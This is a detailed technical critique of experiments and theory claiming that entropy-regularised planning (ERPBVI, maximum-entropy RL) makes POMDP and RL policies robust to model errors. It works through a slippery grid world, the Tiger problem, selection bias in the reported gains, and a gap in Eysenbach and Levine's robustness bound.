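In the example with the passage, let p be 0.3 and let the goal be ten moves beyond the fourth cell. After four moves, a correctly updated belief gives a probability of 0.24 to the fourth cell, 0.41 to the third and 0.35 to cells further back. Even a planner that expects no more slips would see that turning now is a bad idea. With γ = 0.95, the expected return is

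0.24 × 0.60 − 0.76 × 0.95 = −0.58.

The same planner calculates an expected return of 0.50 for trying to move right three more times before turning. PBVI already has the alpha vector for this plan, because it is the best plan for an agent that knows it is in the first cell to the right. The ordinary policy would therefore keep trying to move right until it was fairly sure it had arrived, while an agent with the no-slip belief would turn at once.

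The usual software suggests that the tests used the no-slip belief. Delecki and colleagues released an implementation in Julia, for which the JuliaPOMDP project maintains a standard set of POMDP tools. According to JuliaPOMDP's *Simulation Standard*, a simulation draws the agent's movements from the problem under test but takes the belief updater from the policy unless the user supplies another. *Implemented Policies* explains that an alpha-vector policy stores the POMDP it was built with, and *Implemented Belief Updaters* describes a discrete updater that works from whichever single POMDP it receives. If Delecki and colleagues used these tools with default settings, the belief came from the nominal, no-slip model.

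An observation can also contradict the agent's belief. After a slip, the agent sometimes believes it has reached the goal while its sensor reports a normal cell. If the sensor makes no errors, the nominal model gives this observation a probability of zero. The belief update would then divide by zero, so the software needs a special rule for this case.

One such rule appears in the *Beliefs* chapter of *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), a textbook that shares two authors with the ERPBVI paper. The chapter's code responds to an impossible observation by giving every state the same probability. In the grid world, this would remove the agent's false certainty and let it start locating itself again. If the software instead kept the old belief, the agent would go on acting as if it had arrived. If the software stopped with an error, the experimenters would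 have had to decide how to count the run.

The rule could affect the comparison between the two planners. If the agent still believes that the run is over, it assigns every action the same value. A deterministic policy breaks the tie the same way every time and may push against a wall until the simulation ends. A softmax policy at any positive temperature chooses uniformly at random among tied actions, so the agent wanders until it reaches the goal or a failure cell. Whether wandering is an improvement depends on what is nearby. In a corridor with the goal on one side and a failure cell on the other, wandering has an average return of zero, the same as standing still.

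### Why random actions can help an agent that is lost

Randomness can help an agent that cannot tell its states apart. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. They proved that the best random policy of this kind can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount.

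Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and takes the agent to the second state, while B gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the second state the actions are reversed: B gives R and takes the agent back, and A gives −R and leaves it there. A deterministic memoryless agent has to repeat the same action forever. At best it earns R once and then −R at every later step. An agent that tosses a fair coin gets an average of zero per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

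| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Alternating A and B | 8 at worst |
| Choosing with full sight of the state | 10 |

Multiplying R by ten multiplies all of these returns by ten, so the gap between the coin and the fixed action has no limit. The third row comes from the same paper. An agent that alternates may start on the wrong action and lose R once, but it then earns R at every step. It only has to remember its last action. Singh and colleagues restricted themselves to memoryless policies because a search over policies with memory can require too much computation to be practical, and they acknowledge that this is the only justification.

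The ERPBVI agent has a memory, its belief, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But once slips have occurred, the belief no longer identifies the agent's cell. The same believed cell can correspond to several actual cells, much as one observation corresponds to two states in the example. A deterministic policy takes the same action in all of them. If that action is disastrous in some of them, a policy that sometimes takes another action can do better.

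The passage example shows how much an entropy bonus might help. An agent that believes it is in the fourth cell, against the wall, can turn up or push right again, and each push that doesn't slip makes up for one earlier slip. At λ = 0.02, the push is 0.22 times as likely as the turn. If we ignore the agent's other options, it pushes at least once before turning in 18% of runs.

An ordinary planner with a slip probability of 0.1 in its nominal model can serve as a comparison. Because it allows for having fallen behind, its best number of moves to the right is six instead of four. The table shows the probability that each agent is below the passage when it turns. The last column gives the return each agent loses at this point if there are no slips.

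| Policy | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | Loss without slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, planned without slips | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Softmax at λ = 0.02, planned without slips | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary, planned with a slip probability of 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.058 |

The softmax policy gets about six more runs in a hundred into the passage at p = 0.3. With a difference of about 1.5 between success and failure, this would add roughly 0.09 on average. That matches the gain in the real experiment, but that grid has a different layout, so the match shows only that the mechanism could produce an effect of the right size.

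Raising the temperature cannot bring the softmax policy close to that of the planner that accounts for slips. Pushing right is the worse action under the nominal model, so the softmax never makes it more likely than turning. With only these two options, even an infinite temperature would make the agent push just once on average before turning, and at p = 0.3 it would be below the passage 46% of the time. With all four actions available, a temperature that high would also make the agent choose moves into failure cells.

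Random moves can also do harm when the belief is wrong. The softmax avoids failure cells next to the believed position, so a detour that would be safe from there can end in a failure cell if the agent is actually somewhere else. The longer path probably reduces this danger by keeping the agent further from failure cells, so that turning one cell early is less likely to lead into one. Delecki and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the longer path and how much from random moves along the way.

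### How much of the gain could be chance

For each slip probability, Delecki and colleagues report whichever of 30 temperatures had the highest return at that probability. The gains are therefore upper limits for an agent that doesn't know how often it will slip, even with exact measurements of return.

Measurement error makes this worse. Simulated returns are averages over a limited number of runs, or rollouts, so they are too high for some temperatures and too low for others. Choosing the highest average favours temperatures whose returns were overestimated. If 30 policies are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best result will be too high by 2.04 standard errors on average.

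For the Tiger problem, their other robustness test, Delecki and colleagues used 100 rollouts. They do not give a number for the grid world. Suppose it was also 100, and that half the runs ended at the goal with a discounted return of 0.6 and half in a failure cell with −0.8. The standard deviation of the return would be 0.7 and the standard error of each average 0.7/√100 = 0.07. If the entropy bonus had no effect at all, the best of the 30 temperatures would still show an average gain of

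2.04 × 0.07 = 0.14.

All three reported gains are smaller than this. The expected chance gain would fall to 0.03, the gain reported for a slip probability of 0.1, only if about 99 in every 100 runs ended the same way.

The calculation probably overstates the problem, because high temperatures give nearly random policies, which do badly and have little chance of scoring best. Half of the 30 temperatures are above 0.1. If only the other 15 had a realistic chance of scoring best, the expected maximum would be 1.74 standard errors, or 0.12.

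The errors may also have been correlated. If every policy was simulated with the same sequence of random numbers, a run with many slips would have lowered all the averages together. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.65 standard errors, or 0.045. If each policy was simulated with its own random numbers, the errors would be independent, even for identical policies.

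The number of rollouts matters most. With 10,000 rollouts and independent errors, the gain expected from chance alone would be only 0.014, so the gains of 0.09 and 0.06 would be hard to attribute to chance. Error bars would settle the matter, but the results table has none. It is common to include them. For example, JuliaPOMDP's *Simulations Examples* gives a 95% interval beside each average, such as −15.24 ± 1.84 for one policy and −15.86 ± 1.95 for another, so readers can see that the difference may be noise.

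Delecki and colleagues found that ERPBVI did better than PBVI over a range of temperatures. This is evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than it seems, because every temperature is compared with the same PBVI estimate. If that estimate were one standard error too low, ERPBVI would look 0.07 better than it was at every temperature. An error at least that large in that direction occurs 16% of the time.

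Some entropy probably helps in this grid when slips are common. There is a plausible mechanism, and the best temperature is about what we would expect given how much wasted moves hurt performance. The size of the gain is much less certain. The rise from 0.03 to 0.09 and the fall to 0.06 are small enough that they could easily be noise.

### Missing comparisons

The experiment compares ERPBVI only with an ordinary planner whose model gives slips zero probability. This is a weak baseline, because simple changes would improve it.

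The most obvious remedy is to include a small slip probability in the nominal model. More generally, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray recommend simpler models that spread their probability more widely when the transition and observation models are not well known, because overconfident models make the belief brittle. A planner that allows for slips would keep some probability on the cells behind its expected position, and it might push against walls to find out where it is. In the passage example, a planner that assumed a slip probability of 0.1 did far better than the softmax policy when the true probability was 0.3, even though its model was also wrong. It lost more when there were no slips, so a fair comparison has to include that loss.

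Another missing baseline is a softmax over ordinary PBVI values, which Delecki and colleagues used only in their goal-inference experiments. The JuliaPOMDP tools already include a softmax policy for action values, though it is meant for exploration during learning.

A robust planner would be the hardest baseline to beat. Such planners also exist for POMDPs. Robohub's *learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* describes a method that takes a set of POMDPs with the same structure but different dynamics or rewards, and scores each controller by its performance in the worst of them. For the grid world, the set could contain one model for each slip probability from 0 to 0.5.

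### A fairer test

A better experiment would choose the temperature without using the test results. The experimenters could compare the 30 temperatures at slip probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, pick the one with the highest average return, and test only that one at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its test results would then no longer be inflated by choosing the temperature that happened to do best on them. Selecting the temperature on some grid layouts and testing it on others would also show whether a value like 0.02 works beyond a single grid.

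A temperature chosen at slip probabilities of 0.05 to 0.4 reflects how often the agent slips. For a fair comparison, the other planners should be tuned on the same data, including the value assumed by the planner with a small slip probability and the robust planner's uncertainty set.

To find out why a policy does well, the experimenters would also need to vary the model behind the belief separately from the model behind the plan:

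| Policy | Model used for the belief | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, planned without slips | No slips | The baseline |
| Ordinary, planned without slips | True slip probability | How much return the wrong belief costs |
| ERPBVI, planned without slips | No slips | The effect of the entropy bonus |
| ERPBVI, planned without slips | True slip probability | Whether the bonus still helps when the belief is right |
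| Softmax over ordinary values | No slips | Whether planning with the bonus adds anything to random noise |
| Ordinary, planned with a small slip probability | The same small slip probability | Whether a less confident model does better than entropy |
| Robust planner | Its own set of models | How much a direct treatment of model error gains |

If the bonus helped in the third row but not in the fourth, its benefit would come from compensating for a wrong belief, and improving the belief update would be the more direct fix. The experimenters would also have to state what the agent does after an observation that has zero probability under its model, and use the same rule for every policy.

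The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 0.7, measuring a difference of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 39,000 independent runs of each policy. Using the same random numbers for both policies reduces the number of runs needed. The experimenter draws one number in advance for each time step of a run, and a move at that step slips under either policy if the number is below p. If this gives the paired returns a correlation of 0.9, about 3,900 runs of each policy are enough.

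For a grid this simple, the experimenters may not need simulation. As long as the belief puts all its probability on one cell, the actual cell and the believed cell together determine what can happen next. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 10,000 such pairs, and a computer can find the expected return of each by solving a system of linear equations. The results would then have no sampling error, so no temperature would look good by chance. Beliefs that spread over several cells, such as those after an impossible observation, would need extra states or a large simulation.

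The results should include the loss under the nominal model next to each gain, since choosing a temperature means weighing one against the other. For example, suppose the chosen temperature lost 0.02 without slips and gained 0.06 at a slip probability of 0.3. If those were the only two possibilities, the entropy bonus would be worth having if the slippery case had a probability above 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06), or 25%.

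## The Tiger problem with worse hearing than planned for

Delecki and colleagues also tested ERPBVI with an error in the observation model, using a small standard problem called Tiger. The nominal transition probabilities were correct throughout, and only the agent's hearing differed from what the planner had assumed.

### The problem and the test

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) describes an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. It scores −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. When it listens, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

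A sound from the left cancels a sound from the right, so the belief depends only on the lead, the number of extra sounds from one side. If the hearing accuracy is q, a lead of n means the tiger is on that side with probability qⁿ/(qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ). Kaelbling (1998) shows that the best policy at an accuracy of 0.85 is to listen until the lead is two and then open the other door. At 0.65, the agent needs a lead of five before opening a door.

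Delecki and colleagues planned with an accuracy of 0.85 and tested with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. They estimated each policy's return from 100 rollouts of 100 steps, for 30 temperatures between 0.01 and 100. The largest gains over PBVI were:

| True hearing accuracy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain under mismatch | 0.0 | 11.81 | 22.62 |

When hearing was poor, ERPBVI did better than PBVI at temperatures around λ = 1. When hearing accuracy was 0.85, as planned for, ERPBVI could at best match PBVI.

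### Why the ordinary policy fails

At a lead of two, the agent assigns probability 0.97 to having found the safe door. With worse hearing, this probability is too high, and opening the door is no longer worth the risk.

The cost over a whole run is easy to calculate. After every two listens, the agent either has a lead of two, with probability s = q² + (1 − q)², or is back at zero. The average discount on the reward for opening is therefore g = sγ²/(1 − (1 − s)γ²). If opening is worth R on average, the expected return V satisfies

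V = −(1 − g)/(1 − γ) + gR + γgV.

The three terms are the cost of listening, the result of opening the door and the value of starting again. Delecki and colleagues do not give the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the results are:

| True hearing accuracy | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opened door is safe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Average reward for opening it | 8.7 | 6.7 | −7.1 | −23.9 |
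| Average number of listens first | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Expected return of the run | 33.1 | 19.4 | −45.7 | −108.6 |

An agent that listened forever would get −20. At an accuracy of 0.75, opening a door at a lead of two has an expected reward of exactly −1, the same as listening, so below that accuracy the ordinary policy is worse than listening forever.

The reported gains make sense only if the agents kept updating their beliefs with the nominal accuracy of 0.85. The ordinary policy opens a door when its belief passes about 0.96. If the agent had updated its belief with the true accuracy, it would have waited for a lead of four at 0.7 and eight at 0.6. Those leads are the best possible, with returns of −7.7 and −17.8, so an entropy bonus could not have improved the returns. The agents in the grid-world tests probably used the no-slip model in the same way.

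### How the bonus delays opening

Delecki and colleagues attribute the gains to entropy regularisation leading to policies that "place less trust in the observation model". They report returns but not how often the agents listened or opened a door, so the paper does not show this reduced trust directly. The values of the choices under the nominal model may explain the gains more specifically. The table lists these values, followed by the probability that a softmax policy over them opens a door.

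| Lead | Value of opening | Value of listening | Opens at λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −26.6 | 19.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 21.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

At a lead of two, opening is only 0.7 better than listening again, so at λ = 1 the agent listens again a third of the time. It almost never opens a door too early, because opening at a lead of one is 9.5 worse than listening. At this temperature, adding the future entropy bonuses to the values barely changes the gap at a lead of two.

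The agent's belief is as overconfident as before, but the agent acts on it a little later on average. This delay helps because the second-best action under the nominal model happens to be the cautious one.

This mechanism predicts gains of about the right size. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, the softmax policy gains 11 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 21 at 0.6. With λ = 2, it gains 13 and 25 at the same accuracies. Delecki and colleagues report gains of 11.81 and 22.62, which lie between these values.

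The gains are still small compared with what a more cautious plan would achieve. An ordinary planner that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 would wait for a lead of three. The table compares expected returns, again with γ = 0.95:

| Policy | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, opens at a lead of two | 33.1 | 19.4 | 1.7 | −45.7 | −108.6 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 28.6 | 18.0 | 4.1 | −34.3 | −87.9 |
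| Opens at a lead of three | 22.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 | −12.8 | −47.8 |
| Opens at a lead of five | 6.1 | 2.9 | −0.4 | −8.3 | −21.4 |
| Never opens | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The softmax policy gives up 1.4 under the nominal model and starts to gain when the accuracy falls below about 0.83. Waiting for a lead of three gives up 3.1 but gains 33 at an accuracy of 0.7, about three times as much as the softmax policy gains. At accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6, even a policy that never opens a door does much better than the softmax policy.

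In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used trial-and-error learning to train ten policies at each of five temperature settings to control chaotic systems. They found that policies trained with an entropy bonus were more robust to observation noise. The policies respond to the current observation without keeping a belief, so they cannot collect evidence over several steps as the Tiger agent does. The researchers measured robustness as the increase in cost under noise, divided by the cost without noise. A policy with a high cost even without noise can score well on this measure, so the scores do not show which policy would have the lowest cost under noise.

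### Why better hearing brings no gain

At an accuracy of 0.9, the nominal model is wrong but its plan is still the best one. With a lead of one, the agent would be right 90% of the time, but opening would return −1 on average, so it should keep listening. A lead of three would raise the chance of being right only from 0.988 to 0.999, which does not justify the extra listening. The model error therefore does not reduce the ordinary policy's return, and any change the bonus makes can only reduce it. At λ = 1 the loss is 4.5, more than three times the loss at an accuracy of 0.85, because the extra listening delays rewards that are now more certain.

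The zero gain at 0.9 is also weak evidence that the other gains did not come purely from reporting the luckiest of 30 temperatures. Eight of the temperatures are below 0.1 and give practically the ordinary policy. If all the simulations were independent, at least one of these eight would beat the PBVI estimate by chance eight times in nine. The evidence is weak because a one-in-nine result is not very unusual, and because the returns are less noisy at 0.9, where the agent rarely meets the tiger. The standard error of a 100-rollout average is about 2 at 0.9, compared with 6 at 0.7 and 7 at 0.6. The zero could also mean that every policy was simulated with the same random numbers, which would make the low-temperature policies tie with PBVI exactly.

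### The collapse at high temperatures

As λ grows, the agent begins to open doors too early. At λ = 10, it opens a door after a single sound 28% of the time. Doing so gives an average reward of −6.5 at the planned accuracy and −34 at an accuracy of 0.6.

In the limit, the agent chooses uniformly among listening and the two doors. Listening costs 1, and opening a door at random is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the average reward per step is

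(−1 − 45 − 45)/3 = −30.3.

Over 100 steps with γ = 0.95, this adds up to about −600, far below the ordinary policy's return even at an accuracy of 0.6. The result is the same at every accuracy because the agent ignores what it hears.

### Measuring how much observation error a policy tolerates

Testing three accuracies does not show at what point a policy starts to fail. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates this point for a fixed policy. The user chooses the largest acceptable loss of value, and the method finds the largest δ for which the loss stays within that limit whenever every observation probability is within δ of its nominal value.

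The method tries a value of δ, computes the worst case and then halves the search interval. This works because a larger δ allows more models, so the worst-case value cannot rise as δ increases. Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller, a set of memory nodes that each specify an action and the next node for each observation. In the controller for the Tiger policy, each node represents a value of the lead.

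The worst case depends on whether the sensor error can change over time. In the "sticky" version, the error is fixed for each state and action. In the "non-sticky" version, it can also depend on the agent's history. The non-sticky version gives a more pessimistic result but is much easier to compute, and its algorithm handled problems whose combined model had more than a million states. In Tiger, the two versions gave almost the same results.

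The non-sticky results for three benchmark problems were:

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | 1 |

In Baby, the agent decides when to feed a baby that may or may not be crying from hunger. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to judge which rocks are worth sampling. Even with the worst possible sensor, the RockSample policy loses only 35% of its value, so it tolerates any sensor error when the acceptable loss is above 35%.

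Tiger is far more sensitive. A fall in listening accuracy from 0.85 to 0.803 removes 85% of the policy's value. The return formula above gives the same loss with γ = 0.95, which supports using that discount factor here. An experimenter would need about 51,000 trial listens to confirm an accuracy of 0.85 to within 0.0031, the tolerance for a 5% loss. Delecki and colleagues tested an accuracy of 0.7, an error of 0.15, which is about three times the error that removes 85% of the value.

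Kraske and colleagues did not test entropy-regularised policies. In the return calculation for Tiger, the ordinary policy's return stays positive until hearing accuracy falls to about 0.80, and the softmax policy's return at λ = 1 stays positive until about 0.79. The entropy bonus therefore reduces the damage from very poor hearing but hardly widens the range of accuracies at which the return is positive.

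A policy designed for a poor sensor can tolerate much more error than one designed for a good sensor. In one case study, Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90% accuracy. With their intended machines, both policies accepted about 1% of faulty parts. The second policy could withstand much more measurement error before that percentage exceeded a given limit.

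### What a test for transition errors would need

In each time step of Kraske and colleagues' model, the state changes with fixed probabilities, and then the agent receives an observation whose probability may vary within δ. A test for transition errors could instead fix the observation probabilities and let the state-change probabilities vary. The search over δ would work the same way.

Transition errors, however, can do damage in more ways than observation errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) divides the error in a belief into new error from the observation model, new error from the transition model and old error carried over from earlier steps. In Tiger, only the observation model adds error, and opening a door clears the accumulated error. A wrong transition model adds error whenever the agent moves, and it also changes where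 the agent actually ends up.

Applying the method to the grid world would require changing the set of allowed models. Kraske and colleagues assume that an observation with zero probability under the nominal model remains impossible. If the transition test used the same rule, a nominal model without slips would rule out every slip, and any policy would appear perfectly robust. The test would have to allow outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model. It would also need a controller that specifies what to do after observations that are impossible under that model, since Kraske and colleagues' controllers cover only the possible ones.

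The slip probability should also be the same in every cell. If it could vary freely, the worst case would put the slips where they do the most harm, which is more pessimistic than assuming the robot has generally poor grip. With a single slip probability p, the experimenter could calculate each policy's return as p rises from zero and record the value of p at which the return first falls below an acceptable level. For an ERPBVI policy, the calculation would also include the probability of each action.

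All policies should have to meet the same minimum return. If each policy were allowed to lose 5% of its own nominal value, a high-temperature policy could appear robust simply because its nominal value was lower.

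## Robot tasks with changed dynamics, and the theorem behind the robustness claim

An agent that sees its state cannot lose track of where it is, so an entropy bonus would have to help it in some other way. The best-known argument that it does is in Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021, revised 2022). They argue that an agent trained with the bonus maximises a lower bound on its return in the worst of a set of changed environments. They also tested the idea on simulated robots, with the training simulator as the nominal model. They claim that the bonus is much simpler than methods designed for robustness, not that it performs better.

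### Robustness to changed rewards

The argument starts with rewards. An imagined adversary looks at the agent's policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r̃ to make the agent do as badly as possible. For a single choice, the adversary may use any r̃ that satisfies

Σₐ exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/λ) ≤ 1.

The lowest expected reward the adversary can cause is the original expected reward plus λH(π), which is what an entropy-regularised agent maximises. The adversary achieves this by changing the reward to r̃(a) = r(a) − λ log π(a).

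Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between an action with reward 2 and an action with reward 1. At λ = 1, the softmax policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The worst the adversary can then do is set both rewards to 2.31, so the agent gets 2.31 whichever action it takes. An agent that always takes the better action is guaranteed only 2, because the adversary can leave that reward almost unchanged and make the other one very large.

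Oddly, the adversary in this guarantee can only raise rewards, because each term of the sum must be at most 1. The original reward is not in the set, and the softmax agent earns just 1.73 under it. Eysenbach and Levine were also surprised to find that a higher temperature makes the set smaller.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace both oddities to a missing constant. They subtract λ log K from the objective, where K is the number of actions. With a fixed number of steps, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes the set of rewards the adversary can choose from, because the average of the exponential terms, rather than their sum, must now be at most 1. The set then includes the original reward and grows with the temperature. The adversary can lower some rewards if it raises others.

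| Policy in the bandit, λ = 1 | Original reward | Worst case, plain entropy | Worst case, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax | 1.73 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 2.19 | 1.50 |

With the constant, the softmax policy loses 0.27 under the original reward and gains 0.31 in the worst case. At λ = 2 the set is larger, and the best guaranteed reward falls from 1.62 to 1.56.

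Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add a budget ε, which lets the adversary lower rewards further. The worst-case return is then

expected return + λ × (policy entropy − log K) − ε,

with the entropy summed over the run in the same way as the rewards, and log K subtracted for each choice.

This version can cover a slip in a single decision. In the earlier choice between a short route, a long route and a failure cell, a slip probability of 0.3 lowered the value of the short route from 0.95 to 0.365. At λ = 0.3, a budget of 0.33 is just enough to cover that change. The formula then guarantees a return of 0.43 for the softmax policy and 0.29 for always taking the short route. The actual returns are 0.53 and 0.365, so the guarantees put the two policies in the right order and explain part of the softmax policy's gain.

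Eysenbach and Levine also work in the other direction, from a set of possible rewards to a policy that does well under all of them. For any such set, there is a reward function whose entropy-regularised solution is this policy, but that function is the logarithm of the policy itself, so finding it requires solving the problem first. They therefore tested an approximation on ten bandits, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. It reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random. The approximation takes the set of possible rewards as input, which an ordinary agent with an entropy bonus does not.

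### The bound for changed dynamics

In a task with several steps, a slip changes where the agent goes as well as the reward it receives. Eysenbach and Levine handle this by turning a change in transition probabilities into a change in reward.

They consider runs of N steps without discounting. T is the nominal transition model and T̃ the changed one. The theorem requires every reward to be positive, and it replaces the reward r with a pessimistic reward:

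r̄(s, a) = (1/N) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

The last term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal model. It is zero if moves are deterministic. The logarithm makes the reward pessimistic because it penalises low rewards heavily. For example, a reward of 1 becomes 0, while a reward of 0.01 becomes −4.6.

The adversary may use any T̃ whose divergence from T, added up over the states the agent visits, stays within a budget ε. The divergence in a state s is

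log Σₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) / T̃(s′ | s, a).

Let J̄ be the agent's expected total of pessimistic rewards and policy entropy under the nominal model, with λ = 1. The published bound is that the agent's return under every allowed T̃ is at least N × exp(J̄). The proof has four steps:

1. Write the return under T̃ as an average over nominal runs, weighting each run by how much more or less likely T̃ makes it. Runs that are impossible under the nominal model drop out. This can only lower the total, because rewards are positive.
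2. Take the logarithm. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Using this twice leaves the average log reward plus a sum of log T̃ − log T over the steps. The changed transitions now look like a changed reward.
3. Find the adversary's worst choice within its budget. As in the reward problem, the answer contains an entropy, here that of the action and next state together. This is the policy entropy plus the transition entropy in r̄.
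4. Undo the logarithm.

The published proof has a gap at step 3. A minimum under a budget ε equals the entropy minus ε, but Eysenbach and Levine leave out the −ε, so the bound should be N × exp(J̄ − ε).

Their reward proof has the same gap, but setting the budget to zero fixes it. That fix doesn't work for transitions because probabilities, unlike rewards, can't rise without limit. They have to sum to one, so the divergence is always at least log K per step and no model satisfies a budget of zero. Ashlag and colleagues do subtract ε in their bound for changed dynamics, but that bound is for a bonus on the entropy of the states an agent visits.

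A one-step example shows that the omission matters. An agent chooses uniformly among four deterministic moves, each with a reward of 1, and the adversary changes nothing. J̄ is log 4, so the published lower bound on the return is 4. The agent earns only 1, or 2.39 if its entropy is included, as in the theorem's wording. Changing nothing already uses a budget of log 4, and subtracting that from J̄ gives the correct bound of 1.

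### What the bound gives for slips

Suppose that an agent has four actions, the nominal moves are deterministic and every move slips with probability p. Each action's intended next state has a nominal probability of 1 and a true probability of 1 − p. The divergence per step is therefore log(4/(1 − p)):

| True slip probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget needed per step | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.74 | 2.08 |

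With four actions, a policy's entropy is at most log 4 = 1.39, which is the budget for no slips. Useful policies have less entropy. For example, the softmax policy at λ = 0.02 has an entropy of 0.62, using the approximate costs given earlier for mistakes in the grid world.

Eysenbach and Levine link the two quantities with a lemma stating that the budget is at least the policy's total entropy. The derivation in their appendix has two terms, the policy entropy and a measure of how unlikely the nominal outcomes are under T̃. For a uniform policy and a slip probability of 0.3, these are 1.39 and 0.36, which before rounding add up to the 1.74 in the table. Only the second term, which comes from the adversary's model, allows for slips.

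Restoring the −ε gives entropy a different role from the one it has in the lemma. The designer can choose a budget of any size. Each unit of budget divides the guaranteed return by e, or about 2.7, while each unit of total policy entropy multiplies it by the same factor.

For slips, a simpler argument gives a lower bound that is at least as good. When p = 0.3, an agent makes ten moves without slipping with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. Since rewards are positive, any policy must keep at least 2.8% of its nominal return. The corrected theorem gives the same bound if the policy is uniformly random and all rewards are equal. Otherwise its bound is lower, by a factor of about a million if the policy is deterministic. The theorem therefore provides no reason to expect a random policy to cope better with slips.

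When moves are deterministic, the worst case in the proof is an adversary that makes the agent's most frequent actions fail most often. Spreading probability over several actions is a sensible defence against that. But a robot with poor grip slips whichever way it moves, so spreading its choices doesn't protect it in the same way.

### Other limits of the theorem

The theorem guarantees that a policy is robust for a reward r only if the agent trains on a different reward, r̄. Training on r̄ instead of r can lead to very different behaviour. In a run of 100 steps, r̄ divides each log reward by 100, while the entropy bonus keeps its full weight. If one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 0.01, and the choice has no later consequences, the agent trained on r̄ takes the worse action 49% of the time. If the transition entropy varies between states, the agent also has to estimate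 it, which Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge is hard.

The theorem does not cover the grid world or Tiger. Both have rewards of −1, which have no real logarithm, and in both the agent cannot see the state. Adding a constant to every reward would make them positive, but the policy would depend on the constant chosen. In the grid world, adding 1.01 would turn the failure reward into 0.01, which has a logarithm of −4.6. Adding 1.1 would turn it into 0.1, which has a logarithm of −2.3, so failure would count about half as much.

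The uncertainty set is also unusual because, for deterministic moves, the divergence depends on how much probability leaves the intended next state, not on where it goes. A 30% chance of staying in place uses the same budget as a 30% chance of falling into a pit. The sum covers every action, so an error in an action the agent never takes also uses up budget. If that action slips 90% of the time and the other three never do, the divergence rises from 1.39 to log 13 = 2.56.

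In an example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine let the adversary shift the average next state only if it also makes the noise larger. They note that the divergence would be infinite if the noise stayed the same, so the set excludes a plain shift, perhaps the most natural model error. They also warn that the bonus may not protect against the sets that robust planners normally use. Ashlag and colleagues later proved that no bonus based only on the policy and the nominal transition model can exactly reproduce a robust return over changed transitions.

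### The robot experiments of 2021

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are better evidence for the entropy bonus than their theorem is. The experiments mostly used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. Training appears to have used each task's usual reward instead of r̄, so the results test the general claim that entropy helps, not the theorem.

In the pusher task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. The agents trained without obstacles. For the test, the researchers placed three 3-cm-wide blocks roughly halfway between the puck's starting position and the goal. The entropy-regularised agent used λ = 0.01, and the comparison agent used the same code with λ = 0.00001. Each ran for 100 episodes from one fixed starting state. The comparison agent always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the blocks. The entropy-regularised agent had learned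 several routes and often went around the blocks.

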